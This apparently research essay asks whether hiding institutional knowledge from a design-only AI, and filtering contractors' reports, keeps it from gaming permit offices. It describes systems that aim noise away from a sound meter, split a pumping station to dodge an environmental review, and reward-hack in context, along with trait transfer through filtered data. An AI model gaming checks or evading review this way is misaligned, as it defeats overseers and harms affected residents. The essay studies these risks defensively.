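The best case for ignorance rests on precise local facts of this kind. Drexler argued in 2015 that a system can't work out historically contingent facts (ones that could easily have been otherwise) if nothing in its inputs depends on them. In his example, no system, however intelligent, could guess the words of a language absent from its inputs, because it would have no basis for producing a dictionary of Chinese rather than English or Klingon. He proposed "knowledge metering", in which developers control and audit everything a system receives, and argued that it could keep omitted facts out permanently.

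The talkie project offers some support. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to their model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A model that could deduce the later twentieth century from the earlier part would not have shown this pattern.

Drexler cautioned that developers have to consider what a system can infer from its inputs as well as what they contain. He thought it could be "extraordinarily hard to judge" how much a system can infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world.

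A noise limit shows the difficulty, because it is partly a town's choice and partly guessable from acoustics. One town may choose 45 decibels and another 50, but acoustics includes facts about human hearing. Zero decibels is roughly the quietest sound that a young person with good hearing can detect, and the standard weighting for environmental noise follows the sensitivity of the human ear. A system that has learned acoustics could guess that a limit at a bedroom window, if there is one, is nearer 45 decibels than 90. It couldn't guess the exact figure, the hour when the limit starts to apply or the name of the officer who enforces it.

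The task contains more information about people, as it did with Kumar and Garrabrant's transit system. *Thoughts on Human Models* adds that even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers, especially if the designers wanted the solutions to help with a human problem.

The brief for the pumping station leaks quite a lot in this way. If the station runs all day, 60 litres a second comes to about 5.2 million litres a day, enough for roughly 35,000 people using 150 litres each. The site plan shows a house and a boundary the design may not cross, so somebody apparently controls the land on the other side. The requirement for a spare pump implies that somebody will mind if the water stops. Once the engineers learn about the noise limit, they will probably write it into their next brief, where the system can read it without receiving a report.

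Drexler and Shumailov can therefore both be right, since Drexler's claim applies to a system whose inputs exclude the facts and Shumailov's to one whose inputs contain them. A design-only AI is close to the system Drexler described if it never receives implementers' reports, and closer to Shumailov's if it does. Drexler saw that tasks could carry information about the outside world, and suggested resets to stop that information from accumulating.

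### What a guarantee of zero information leaves out

Even a mathematical guarantee that a model's parameters contain no information about a set of documents would reveal little about what the model could learn next, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. If the training process never touches the documents, and nothing else in training depends on them, then the mutual information between the documents and the parameters is zero. Someone who inspected the parameters would learn nothing about the documents.

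Their simplest example is a model that multiplies its input by a single parameter, a. Each input is +1 or −1, and the right answer is the same as the input. When a is 0, the model always outputs 0, so its output contains no information about the right answer. The error on any example is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a from 0 to 1, and the model then gets every answer right. A single correction was enough because the model's structure suited the task so well.

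A model that has no information about a set of documents may still know about their subject from other documents. For example, a model that has never seen one town's planning file may have seen a hundred other planning files.

Rosati and colleagues also re-examined the models from *Deep Ignorance*, which had seemed to resist attempts to train the biology back in. They multiplied one group of parameters by eight and divided a matching group by eight. In exact arithmetic this leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but it changes how training updates the parameters. After 293 updates, the filtered model answered 58.5% of its training questions correctly without rescaling and 69.3% with it, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. With only three runs of each, the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that much of the apparent resistance came from how the parameters were scaled.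 This result doesn't settle the other tests of resistance that *Deep Ignorance* reported, including much longer training.

A developer who wanted to put filtered material back could also do so reasonably efficiently, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

All of these results concern further training, which changes the system's parameters, whereas a contractor's report leaves them unchanged. Rosati and colleagues say their findings don't undermine limits on information at the time of use. So the guarantee supports Drexler on one point: the system can't know the town's limit before the first report if no input or related document gives any clue to it. But the guarantee doesn't limit what the system can learn from the report itself.

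### Four levels of learning

"The system has learned about the permit office" could describe any of four levels of learning. Some should worry the town much more than others, and each has its own test.

| What the system has learned | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A design failed | The office refused the drawing with the generator 28 metres from the house | Give it the same site again and see whether it proposes the same drawing |
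| A range of designs fails | Anything louder than about 45 decibels at a house gets refused | Ask it to sort new designs for the same town into those that will pass and those that won't |
| Somebody decides | An office applies a limit, and another office or official might decide differently | Move it to another town, or ask it to predict an appeal |
| Something other than the design's merits changes the decision | The officer measures at only one house | Fix the station's real effects and see whether it still finds ways to raise its chances |

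Even the first test isn't trivial, since *Visible but Not Avoided* found that models can propose options again after seeing them rejected. A system passes the second test if it has the kind of knowledge produced by the search through 64 noise limits. It doesn't need any idea of an office for this, because it can treat 45 decibels the same way it treats the bursting pressure of a pipe.

The difference should appear when the system moves to another town. One that treats the noise limit as a physical limit, like a bursting pressure, will confidently design for 45 decibels there too, while one that has inferred that someone sets the limit will be less sure or ask what the new office requires. This test can mislead, because a system could expect noise limits to vary from site to site, as engineers expect soil to, without supposing that a person sets them.

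Appeals are a better test of whether a system has inferred a decision-maker, because the official changes while the site, the drawing and the noise stay the same. A system that has learned only which designs fail has no basis for predicting a different result. One that has inferred a decision-maker should assign the appeal some chance of success, and a higher chance if the first refusal seemed inconsistent with the office's other decisions.

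Most planning appeals in England fail, so a system that always predicted failure would usually be right. Researchers would therefore have to score it on whether it can pick out the appeals that succeed. They would also have to keep material about appeals out of its training, or the test would measure what it learned there instead of what it learned from implementers' reports.

The last test is for the kind of learning that Kumar and Garrabrant feared, in which a system uses its knowledge of the auditors to get past them. Researchers could build a simulated permit office with a known weakness, such as a sound meter that always stands at the same house. They would then let the system choose between a generator that is quieter for everyone and a cheaper one that sends its noise away from the meter. Choosing the cheaper generator once might be luck. If the system kept choosing it, and redirected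 the noise when the researchers moved the meter, it would have found a way to change the permit decision without improving the station.

### Splitting the station in two

A town can be unsafe even if its system never infers a decision-maker, as a hypothetical extension of the pumping station example shows.

Suppose the town's rules require an environmental review of any station that lifts more than 50 litres a second, because large stations can drain the wells of nearby farms. Nobody has told the system. The contractor submits the 60-litre design and reports that it can't go ahead this year. The town still needs 60 litres a second, but the engineers ask for something smaller, and the contractor reports that a 48-litre design went through in eight weeks.

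The system now has feedback that a 60-litre station fails and a 48-litre station passes. To deliver 60 litres with stations of no more than 48, it needs at least two. It draws two 30-litre stations side by side on the same plot. Both fall below the threshold and get their permits, and nobody carries out a review.

The system needed to know only that designs in a certain range fail, not that a review exists, that anyone conducts it or what it is for. Engineers reason the same way when they order a steel tank in two halves because it is too heavy for the crane on site. Nothing in the reports distinguishes a limit set by a crane from one set by a review.

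The crane's limit applies to each lift separately, so lifting a tank in two light halves is as safe as lifting one light tank. But the review threshold is a rough stand-in for the effect of the whole project, and two 30-litre stations drain the wells as much as one 60-litre station.

Planning lawyers call this salami-slicing, and authorities often respond by counting linked projects together. That response might not work for long. Suppose the office refuses the two stations because they are on the same plot, and the contractor again reports only the refusal, not the reason. The system could try stations 500 metres apart, or ask the contractor to submit the second one a year later. After enough reports, it could also learn which distances and delays lead to refusal, and so get round the rule against splitting while still knowing nothing about the people who wrote it.

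This weakens the case for keeping a design system ignorant. The pumping station system has no model of its judges, yet repeated refusals produced a design tailored to the gaps in the town's rules. This is the outer-loop optimisation that Kumar and Garrabrant considered the lesser worry. Ignorance also removes a safeguard, since a system that understood what the review was for could have warned the engineers that splitting the station would defeat that purpose. But the same understanding could help a less scrupulous system split the station more cleverly.

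The engineers can catch this without knowing what the system has learned. They can compare the total flow of all its stations with the threshold, as long as somebody on the project knows the threshold exists.

### Systems that have already read about institutions

Today's leading models, by contrast, are trained on text that includes planning codes, appeal decisions, advice for applicants and many complaints about local councils. Before the first report arrives, such a model can already explain that towns have permit offices, that officials use discretion and that applicants can appeal. It could probably list a dozen ways to influence a planning decision, some of them improper.

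Reports mainly give these models local facts, such as that an office's noise limit is 45 decibels, that the office takes seven weeks to reply, or that one officer cares a good deal about trees. A few such facts can help a lot, as they did for the stronger model in CLR-Bench.

Good results from a leading model therefore don't show that reports teach a system how institutions work. A model that predicts appeals well after ten reports may have predicted them almost as well after none. Researchers could measure what the reports contribute by training a matched pair of models, as Cohen and Levine did, with text about institutions in only one training set. They would give both models the same reports, and run all four tests before and after. The change in each model's results would show how much it had learned from the reports.

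A leading model already knows what a permit office is, so deleting the word "office" from a town's report would achieve very little. Only the local facts are still worth keeping from the system, and by Drexler's argument, these are also the facts it is least able to guess. But they include the noise limit, which the contractor has to pass on to the system if she wants a permit.

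## Can the reports be filtered before the system sees them?

A town that wants its permit could let through only the noise limit from the letter. How much this hides depends on what the filter puts in the letter's place.

The first refusal of the pumping station was for noise alone. The generator stood 28 metres from the nearest house and produced 63 decibels there, above the office's night limit of 45. The system initially treats any limit from 30 to 93 decibels as possible. A filter could turn the refusal into any of these reports.

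| Version | What the system reads | Further designs before a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Full letter | "The council refuses permission. At night the generator would produce 63 decibels at the nearest house, where Policy 12 allows 45. Two neighbours objected. You may appeal." | 1 |
| Category code | "Rejected: noise." | 1 or 2 |
| Numerical limit | "Maximum at point X, 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.: 45 decibels." | 1 |
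| Bare refusal | "Rejected." | 1 to 12 |
| Silence | Nothing, because an engineer changes the drawing | 0 |

If the system sees the full letter, one redesign is enough to get the permit, but the letter undoes much of the work of keeping institutions out of the training data. The system learns that a council decides, that it follows written policies, that neighbours can object and that somebody can overrule the council. It can also infer things that aren't in the letter, for instance that a site with fewer neighbours might get a permit more easily.

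The category code hides the council, the neighbours and the appeal, and at most slows the system a little. Since 63 decibels was too loud, 33 possible limits remain, from 30 to 62. A system that halves the range each time would try 46 decibels, fail, then try 38 and pass. One that immediately moves the generator and orders a heavier enclosure would get down to 42 and pass on its first try. The operator could replace the word "noise" with a meaningless "code 3", but a capable system might work out what the code means after a few projects by noticing that designs with quieter generators stop getting it. The stronger model in CLR-Bench often worked out what an arbitrary label stood for from a few corrections.

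Meeting the numerical limit also takes one redesign. The limit doesn't show that anyone chose the number, so the system could treat it as a physical limit. But the site plan shows a house at point X, and the limit applies when people sleep, so the system might guess that somebody there minds noise. The operator can apply the limit all day instead, which adds little restriction for a generator that runs only in power cuts.

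Reducing the rule to a single point is riskier. Without intending to cheat, the system might meet the limit at X by pointing the exhaust at a different house, because the filter left that house out. Applying the limit at every house on the plan would be safer, even though this gives the system more information.

If the system is told only that the office refused the drawing, it has to guess why. Suppose the office could plausibly object to any of twelve features. Changing one feature per application could take twelve attempts, or almost two years at eight weeks each. The system could instead change all twelve at once, but eleven of those changes would be unnecessary. Either way, it still learns from the refusal that designs can fail for reasons its calculations don't show. The filter should also remove dates, because an eight-week wait suggests that the answer didn't come from a computer.

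Not telling the system about the refusal hides it only if the system doesn't see the changed drawing either. If the engineer moves the generator and then asks the system to reroute the cables, the system can compare the two drawings. It will see that somebody doubled the distance to the house and added a thicker enclosure, and noise is the obvious explanation. To prevent this, the engineer has to reroute the cables without the system's help, or reset the system before showing it the new plan.

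### Why the limit has to get through

If a system's designs meet a limit more often than chance would explain, the reports it reads must reveal something about that limit, however they are worded. The proof assumes that the limit affects the designs only through the reports. This means that the limit wasn't in the system's training or brief, and that nobody edits its drawings or picks the best of several.

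If a filter sends the same reports whatever the office's rule is, the system produces the same designs whatever the rule is. Its chance of satisfying the rule is then no better than that of the best design it could have chosen without information about the rule. If its designs do better than that, the reports must have varied with the rule and so carried information about it.

Counting the possible reports shows how large the effect can be. Let p₀ be the chance that the best blind design satisfies the rule. The filter chooses each report from k possible ones, and the system receives n reports before its final design. The chance p that this design satisfies the rule then has a ceiling:

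p ≤ kⁿ × p₀

There are at most kⁿ possible sequences of reports, and the system has one final design for each sequence. It can succeed only if at least one of those designs satisfies the rule. Each design has at most a p₀ chance of satisfying it, so the chance that at least one does is at most the sum of those chances, kⁿ × p₀. If the system also makes random choices, this bound holds for every possible outcome of those choices, and therefore on average.

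In the earlier example, the office accepted only one of 64 combinations, so a blind design has a 1 in 64 chance of success, or 1.6%. Two yes-or-no reports raise the maximum chance to 4 in 64, or about 6%. Two reports from a list of eight codes raise it to 64 in 64, so the formula no longer rules out guaranteed success. Real reports will often help less than the maximum, but even a short list of codes can carry a lot of information. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, proves more general results for exchanges with many rounds, where the most an observer can gain depends on how many different sequences of outputs the observer could see.

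A blind design, made without any reports, can sometimes do very well. With a generous budget, the system can design a station that produces 30 decibels at the house, which passes under all 64 noise limits. If the budget allows nothing quieter than 50 decibels, a blind design passes under 44 of the 64 limits, or 69%. In that case, only a success rate above 69% would show that the reports had carried information.

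A similar trade-off appears in the control of physical systems. Touchette and Lloyd prove in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit of information a controller gathers lets it reduce a system's entropy, or disorder, by at most one bit more than it could by acting blind. In one example, the controller can either flip a two-state system, like a light switch, or leave it alone. If the switch is equally likely to be on or off, flipping it blind leaves it equally likely to be on or off, but one look lets the controller turn it off reliably. The controller wouldn't need to look if it had an action that turned the switch off whatever its position. The 30-decibel station is like that action because it works whatever the limit is.

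A filter can therefore remove the office, the neighbours and the reason for the refusal. To hide the limit as well, the town has to pay for a design that would pass under any limit, or have people make the change.

A filter can also make the limit less precise. If it rounded every limit down to a multiple of ten, it would send 40 instead of 45. The system could then receive only seven different numbers instead of 64, and the town would pay for up to nine decibels more noise reduction than the office required.

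### Limits that give away the place

A firm that builds in many towns has a further problem, because noise limits vary by town and can identify the town.

In Washington State, the Washington Administrative Code's *Maximum permissible environmental noise levels* allow 55, 57 or 60 decibels at a home by day, depending on the kind of land the noise comes from. The limits are 10 decibels lower between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., so the pumping station's limit of 45 would be ordinary there. EFSEC's *Washington County Noise Ordinances* (2025), from the state council that reviews sites for energy projects, covers all 39 counties. Ten use the state's values, 19 have general rules against nuisance, and seven have no ordinance listed. According to ORIA's *Noise Ordinance*, a state guide for permit applicants, the state limits apply in areas without a noise ordinance. A night limit of 45 could therefore come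 from a large part of the state.

A night limit of 42 decibels reveals much more. Only the King, Snohomish and Walla Walla county ordinances contain it, so it narrows 39 candidates to three. If the filter also passes on the hours, it may narrow them to one, because King County's night lasts until 9 a.m. on weekends.

Two limits together can even distinguish one country from another. *Immissionsrichtwerte nach TA Lärm* (2019), a table from Bavaria's environment agency, the Bayerisches Landesamt für Umwelt, lists German limits of 55 decibels by day and 40 at night for an ordinary residential area. Where the night limit is 45, the day limit is 60 in a mixed area or 63 in an urban one. A day limit of 55 with a night limit of 45 therefore fits Washington but not Germany.

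Even the category code can narrow down the location. According to EFSEC, Grant and Jefferson counties exempt stationary equipment that utilities use to move water from noise rules. If that exemption covers a pumping station's generator, a noise refusal is evidence that the station is in neither county.

A leading language model may have read these ordinances and could name the county. A system with no knowledge of institutions couldn't do that, but it could group its sites by their limits, which would in effect probably group them by permit office. If flat roofs failed at one 42-decibel site, it could then avoid them at the other 42-decibel sites.

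The counting argument also limits this kind of guess, because Mestel covers secrets that are merely related to the one being observed, such as the county behind a noise limit. If all 39 counties were equally likely, a blind guess would be right 2.6% of the time. One report with two possible values could at most double that rate.

The firm could send every site the strictest limit that applies at any of them. For Washington's counties this would be 39 decibels at night, six below the usual 45. At most sites the firm would be paying for more noise reduction than the local limit requires, by doubling the distance to the house or buying better enclosures.

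Moving the point of measurement doesn't help. The filter could specify 57 decibels at 7 metres from the generator instead of 45 at the house, but the system can use acoustics and the site plan to calculate that this means 45 decibels at the house, 28 metres from the generator.

### Two laboratories that chose what to send back

Two laboratory projects show what people report back to an AI when they want its designs to improve. Both used GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 trained on far more than laboratory work. Neither project tried to hide institutions from the model, so although they are evidence of how this kind of feedback runs, they can't show whether hiding institutions from an AI works.

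OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 tried to improve a standard method of molecular cloning, which joins pieces of DNA and puts them into bacteria to be copied. In each of five rounds it proposed eight to ten variants of the joining reaction. Scientists ran them, counted the bacterial colonies and put the best results into the next prompt. The prompts followed a fixed form, with no human input beyond clarifying questions. They also prohibited the use of cell extracts, a limit on the design that people had stated in advance.

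If a reaction needed a custom reagent that the laboratory didn't have, the scientists postponed it to a later round. This is a supply problem, like the pumping station's late pump. Unless the prompts mentioned the delay, GPT-5 could not easily have distinguished a postponed reaction from a poor one, since it received only the best results. A filter could similarly hide a purchasing rule, so that its effects look like an ordinary failure.

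Returning only the best results could mislead the system. The scientists measured each reaction once during these rounds, so one lucky result could bring a whole family of similar reactions into the next round. When they retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects. A contractor who reported only approvals could mislead a system in the same way, because some approvals depend on a lenient officer.

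The larger improvement came from a step where GPT-5 received no feedback. It proposed 13 protocols for getting DNA into the bacteria, all in a single round, and the scientists took the best one. That protocol made the step 36 times as efficient, while the best joining reaction, from the fifth round, brought a 2.6-fold improvement. These were different problems, and the first may have been easier to improve, so the comparison doesn't show that feedback was useless.

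It does suggest a way to use a design-only AI without sending it any reports. The contractor could ask for a dozen stations at different noise levels and submit the one she expects to pass. The information about the limit would then be in her choice, which the system never sees. By the same counting as before, the chance that at least one of the twelve designs satisfies the rule is at most twelve times the chance for the best single design.

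The second project returned more information as it went on. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost of making proteins without growing living cells. After six steps over six months, a test protein cost $422 a gram, 40% less than the best previous result.

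Before the laboratory ran anything, a program checked each design against the available reagents, the permitted volumes and the required layout. Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed, because some would fail the check. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the program was meant to stop experiments that look plausible in text but robots can't carry out.

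At first GPT-5 received only the protein yields. From the fourth step, it also received reagent lot numbers, records of liquid-handling errors and actual incubation times. These technical data also contained information about the organisation. The planned incubation time was 20 hours, but it could reach 30 when the laboratory was busy, so a long incubation was a sign of a heavy workload.

The list of available reagents also worked as a report. GPT-5 kept suggesting reagents that weren't on the list, and the staff added the ones they could buy, so the new list showed which of the suggested reagents they had been able to get. Most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested were never added because nobody sold them.

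Costs and yields improved sharply at the fourth step, but the extra data may not have been the reason. At that step, Smith and colleagues also gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the paper on the best previous method, and they had just improved the DNA and the cell extract.

They also gave it the checking program, which a town that wants to hide its limit should not do. The town could put its 45-decibel limit into a similar program and discard louder designs before the contractor submitted them. But if the program returned its verdicts to the system, the system could find the limit among 64 possibilities with six tests, which would take a few seconds instead of six planning applications. A system with the program's code could read the limit without any tests.

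Checking programs also miss things. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates of experiments they ran. On one plate, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed volume of a compulsory ingredient to make room for others. The total looked correct on paper, but the real mixture was too large, and the staff then changed the program to catch this. On the other plate, a unit conversion error left every well with only the glucose and ribose from GPT-5's recipe. Two in 480 is a very good record, but volumes and stock levels are much easier to put into a program than a planning officer's judgement.

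### Turning a refusal into a technical limit

A filter for permit letters would have to turn sentences into limits that a design system can use. Alnuzha and Bloch (2026), in *Integrating large language models and knowledge graphs for adaptive design review*, tested a related task. A designer types a rule in ordinary language, and a language model (Gemini 3 Pro in their tests) writes code that checks a digital model of a building against the rule. If the code can't be compiled into a runnable program, the language model can try again, up to three attempts in total. The designer reviews the results before the software stores the rule.

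They tried four new rules five times each, and 14 of the 20 trials (70%) succeeded. All ten trials succeeded for the two rules about simple measurements, door width and the ratio of a beam's length to its depth. The software did worse with the two rules about space. It succeeded in three of five trials at checking that bathroom doors open outwards, and in one of five at checking that they don't hit furniture or plumbing.

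In five of the six failures, the program ran normally but gave wrong results. In one case, it reported violations among bathroom doors that all opened the right way. A town therefore couldn't rely on error messages to reveal a bad translation. Alnuzha and Bloch suggest putting violations into a test building to check whether the program catches them. A town could similarly test its filter on old refusals that its staff already understand.

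In the pumping station's noise rule, the number 45 is easy to pass on, but the filter also has to specify where it applies, which could depend on which window faces the generator and whether a wall stands between them. With so few trials, the exact success rates mean little, and models have improved since these tests in January 2026. A filter's task is also harder than the one in the study in one respect, because the designers there stated the rule they wanted and a filter has to find it in a letter. If a refusal had three grounds and the filter translated each correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all three right about a third of the time.

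Rules that people had already checked were much more reliable. The software chose the right stored rule for all 30 requests about six existing rules, and it ran the saved program without asking the language model to write a new one. For a town, most of the danger therefore lies in the first refusal of each kind, so people should spend their checking time there.

Some rules lose part of their meaning when a filter reduces them to a number. Umweltbundesamt's *Sixth General Administrative Provision to the Federal Immission Control Act* (1998), which contains Germany's noise rules, compares its limits with a "rating level", which adjusts the average sound level for features such as an audible tone, sudden bangs or a sensitive time of day. If the hum of its diesel generators added 3 decibels, a station that measured 43 would count as 46 and fail a limit of 45.

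A filter could allow for the hum by sending 42 instead of 45. It would have more trouble with the rule that lets officials consider, in special cases, whether a noise is customary and socially reasonable.

### Does the filter have to understand institutions?

The German rules also show how much information a filter may need to choose the right number. For plants that need a licence under the pollution law, the limit normally applies to the total noise from all such plants, not just the new one. If existing plants already exceed the limit, the authority generally can't refuse a new one for that reason as long as its own noise is at least 6 decibels below the limit. So where the limit is 45 decibels, the filter might have to give the system 45 for one site and 39 for another, depending on the noise from existing plants.

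One objection to filtering is that the filter must understand the institutions that the developers kept the system from learning about. This is not a serious problem if the filter is a person, because a town needs somebody who can read a planning letter anyway. But if the filter is a language model, the project includes an AI that understands permit offices, even though the design system does not.

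Separating the two jobs can still help, because Kumar and Garrabrant's worry was about a single system doing both. A filter that can only choose a number from a fixed list doesn't produce designs, and the list restricts what it can pass on even if it chooses badly. With 64 numbers on the list, each report can carry at most six bits. A filter that writes summaries has no useful limit, since the number of possible hundred-word summaries is enormous.

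The benefit also depends on how the operator judges the filter. If the operator rewards it for the permits the project wins, it may learn to send whatever numbers get designs approved, including numbers that exploit where the officer puts the sound meter. The filter and the design system would then together do what the developers had tried to prevent a single system from doing. It would be better to judge the filter by whether its report agrees with the letter, which a person who hasn't seen the design can check.

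### What a regulator's reasons can protect

A more serious objection is that filtering out the reasons for a refusal may remove safety information. Suppose the office refuses the station because its diesel tank is 20 metres from a well and a leak could get into a family's drinking water. The filter removes the reason and passes on only the requirement that the tank be at least 50 metres from point W. The system moves the tank 50 metres, towards a second well that isn't on the plan. If it had known about the danger of a leak, it could have added a containment wall, which would have protected both wells.

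The regulator's objection to the disinfection unit raises the same problem. If the filter sends only a list of acceptable units, the system can pick one and the station will get its approval. If the filter also reports that no laboratory has tested the rejected unit, the system has a reason not to rely on similar untested equipment elsewhere in the design. Drug companies' press releases often left out the FDA's safety concerns, and a filter that removed every reason would leave out such concerns by design.

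A filter could instead keep any sentence that would still be true if the permit office closed. It would keep a warning that a leaking tank would contaminate the well, but it could remove the policy number and the right of appeal, which would no longer matter.

Noise is harder to divide this way. The 45-decibel limit would disappear if the office did, but the generator would still keep people in the house awake. A designer needs to know this to understand why the noise matters, but it is information about people, which Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to keep away from such a system.

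If the town sends only the number, somebody who has read the full letter should check the final drawing against the letter. An engineer who knew why the office objected to the diesel tank would at least ask whether there were other wells nearby. But this check takes a skilled person's time on every revision, and the more reasons the filter removes, the more people have to check in the design.

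## What happens if the system remembers the reports or is trained on them?

The lesson about noise can persist in four places after the town gets its permit. The project's own record contains every report and revision. A memory shared across projects, such as a library of past designs, carries material from one station to the next. Training can write the lesson into the model's parameters. The engineers and contractors who write the next brief also remember what happened.

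| Where the lesson stays | Example | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The current project's record | "Rejected: noise", and the drawing that followed | Reset the system when the project ends |
| A memory shared across projects | A library of stations that got permits | Delete or edit the entries |
| The parameters | A habit of specifying quiet generators | Return to a version from before the training |
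| The people who write briefs | An engineer who now always asks for 45 decibels | Nobody can |

Remembering the record of a single project is enough to cause problems, even without retraining. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model whose job was to raise engagement on Twitter. Without being retrained between posts, the model could reread its earlier posts and make the next ones more controversial, which raised both engagement and toxicity. A design-only AI that revises its drawings after each refusal is in a similar loop, but it is trying to get permits instead of engagement.

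### Drexler's engineering system

In the 2015 report where he suggested resets, Drexler also sketches an engineering system that could use them. The system divides the work among specialists, each with only the knowledge its job requires.

A "chat-and-sketch bot" discusses the request with users and produces annotated diagrams and tables of requirements. A specification generator turns these into a formal, essentially physical description of the task. Design generators propose candidates, and design evaluators use simulations to help score them against physical constraints. Another specialist translates results back for the users and reports any requirements that are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to meet. A curator picks designs that are novel and perform well and stores them in a catalogue, where the generators can find them later.

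At the pumping station, the contractor would tell the chat-and-sketch bot that the office had found the generator too loud. The specification generator would pass only "at most 45 decibels at point X" to the specialists that design things, so the interface would filter the report.

Drexler thought resetting each specialist between tasks was good engineering practice anyway, because it makes the system's behaviour consistent and its faults easier to trace. He also suggested condensing a trained specialist into a version that can no longer learn.

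The main benefit of resets is that they keep reports from accumulating across projects. With eight possible codes and two reports per project, a system can receive 64 different sequences of reports before it resets. If it remembered forty projects, the number of possible sequences would be 8⁸⁰, which has 73 digits, and the counting argument would put no useful limit on how well the system could match the offices' rules. A system that resets also can't compare projects and notice, for example, that stations below 50 litres a second get their permits sooner.

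### What resets miss

Resetting the system doesn't erase the catalogue of designs. Drexler's criteria for storing a design are novelty and performance, and he doesn't discuss permits. But a firm would probably want to store the designs of stations it had managed to build, and those designs reflect the rules of the offices that approved them.

Suppose the catalogue contains thirty stations from one town, which produce between 36 and 45 decibels at the nearest house, many of them 44 or 45. A system that had just been reset could look them up and infer some kind of limit at 45 decibels, even though it had never read a refusal. Drexler compares the catalogue to a growing set of provisional if-then rules for engineering, and in this case one of those rules would come from the town.

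He also suggests storing designs in a compact, general form, with variables in place of particular values. Storing "an enclosure of thickness *t*" would remove the local figure, though it would still reveal that designers of pumping stations care about noise. The curator could instead store each project's first draft before the office sees it, and keep the draft even if the office refuses it. The catalogue would then contain no information about the office's decisions, as long as the brief contained none either. But the next project might start with another loud generator and lose another eight weeks.

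In practice an engineer would prevent that. After one station, she would write into the next brief that the noise must stay below 45 decibels at every house, that several firms must be able to supply the control equipment, and that a laboratory must have tested the disinfection unit. These requirements all began as implementers' reports, but she has chosen every line of the brief, and the system sees only ordinary requirements with no account of who refused what. The brief therefore leaves out about as much as a good filter would.

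People remember workarounds too. An engineer who recalls that a 48-litre station was approved quickly might put "no station above 48 litres a second" in every brief. The system would then split large stations in two even if it had never received a refusal, and resetting it would make no difference. Somebody who knows about the environmental review has to check the briefs as well as the drawings.

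### Hidden facts in scattered reports

A firm with hundreds of reports may want to train its system on them so that the system doesn't rediscover the same limits on every project. Resetting the system then protects the town only if the fixed state it returns to dates from before that training.

Removing the rule from every report may not keep it out of the system's parameters. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and an unknown "City 50337", such as 16,900 kilometres to Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but no document revealed this, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. The researchers hid five cities this way. When asked to name them, the trained models were right 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning.

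GPT-3.5 essentially failed at this task when it had up to 200 of the statements in its input instead, so it learned something from training on them that it didn't learn from reading them. The researchers didn't let it reason step by step, though, so a current model would probably do much better with the statements in its input.

"City 50337" is much like the code a filter might substitute for an office's name. Suppose the training data include statements that Office 12 refused a station at 52 decibels and accepted one at 44. Enough such statements could teach a system Office 12's limit, even if no report stated it and the system knew nothing about towns. In another of the experiments, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of simple functions could often write down the function. A noise limit is also a simple function, from decibels to yes or no.

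But the city models had already learned about Paris before the experiment began. A system trained without any text about institutions might learn how Office 12 decides without learning that it is a council.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. Treutlein and colleagues used 5,045 training examples for each hidden city. In a test with biased coins, they calculated that a learner would need at least 122 flips to tell a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence. Few firms will get 122 decisions about pumping stations from one office. But the researchers didn't try to find the smallest number of training examples that would work, and a developer could restate each fact in many forms, as they did.

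The models were also unreliable, especially when the data mixed two functions without naming either. In 2024 the researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that mattered for safety. Those models are now old, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both.

### Traits that pass through a filter

If a language model rewrites the reports and the design system then trains on the rewritten versions, the design system may pick up some of the rewriting model's traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any output that referred to the trait. A "student" copy of the same model, trained on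 the numbers, then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour also passed it on through numbers.

Gisler and colleagues ran a test closer to what a filter would do. Their teachers paraphrased 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and another model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher still chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and too small to be sure of for owls. The effect for dolphins was almost as large when the sentences insulted dolphins.

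In those experiments the teacher and the student were the same model, which Cloud and colleagues had thought was important. They showed mathematically that when both start from the same parameters, a training step on the teacher's output tends to move the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. They didn't find the effect between models that started from different parameters.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found that preferences can pass between models even when their starting parameters, training data or architectures differ, though usually more weakly. When a student trained on numbers from a teacher built on the same small Pythia model, it preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did in 97% of runs. The median rise in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. Between the Pythia and OLMo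 model families, the corresponding figures were 14% and 2.5 points. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, sharing the teacher's model gave no consistent advantage, but a filter that passes on only text doesn't provide those probabilities.

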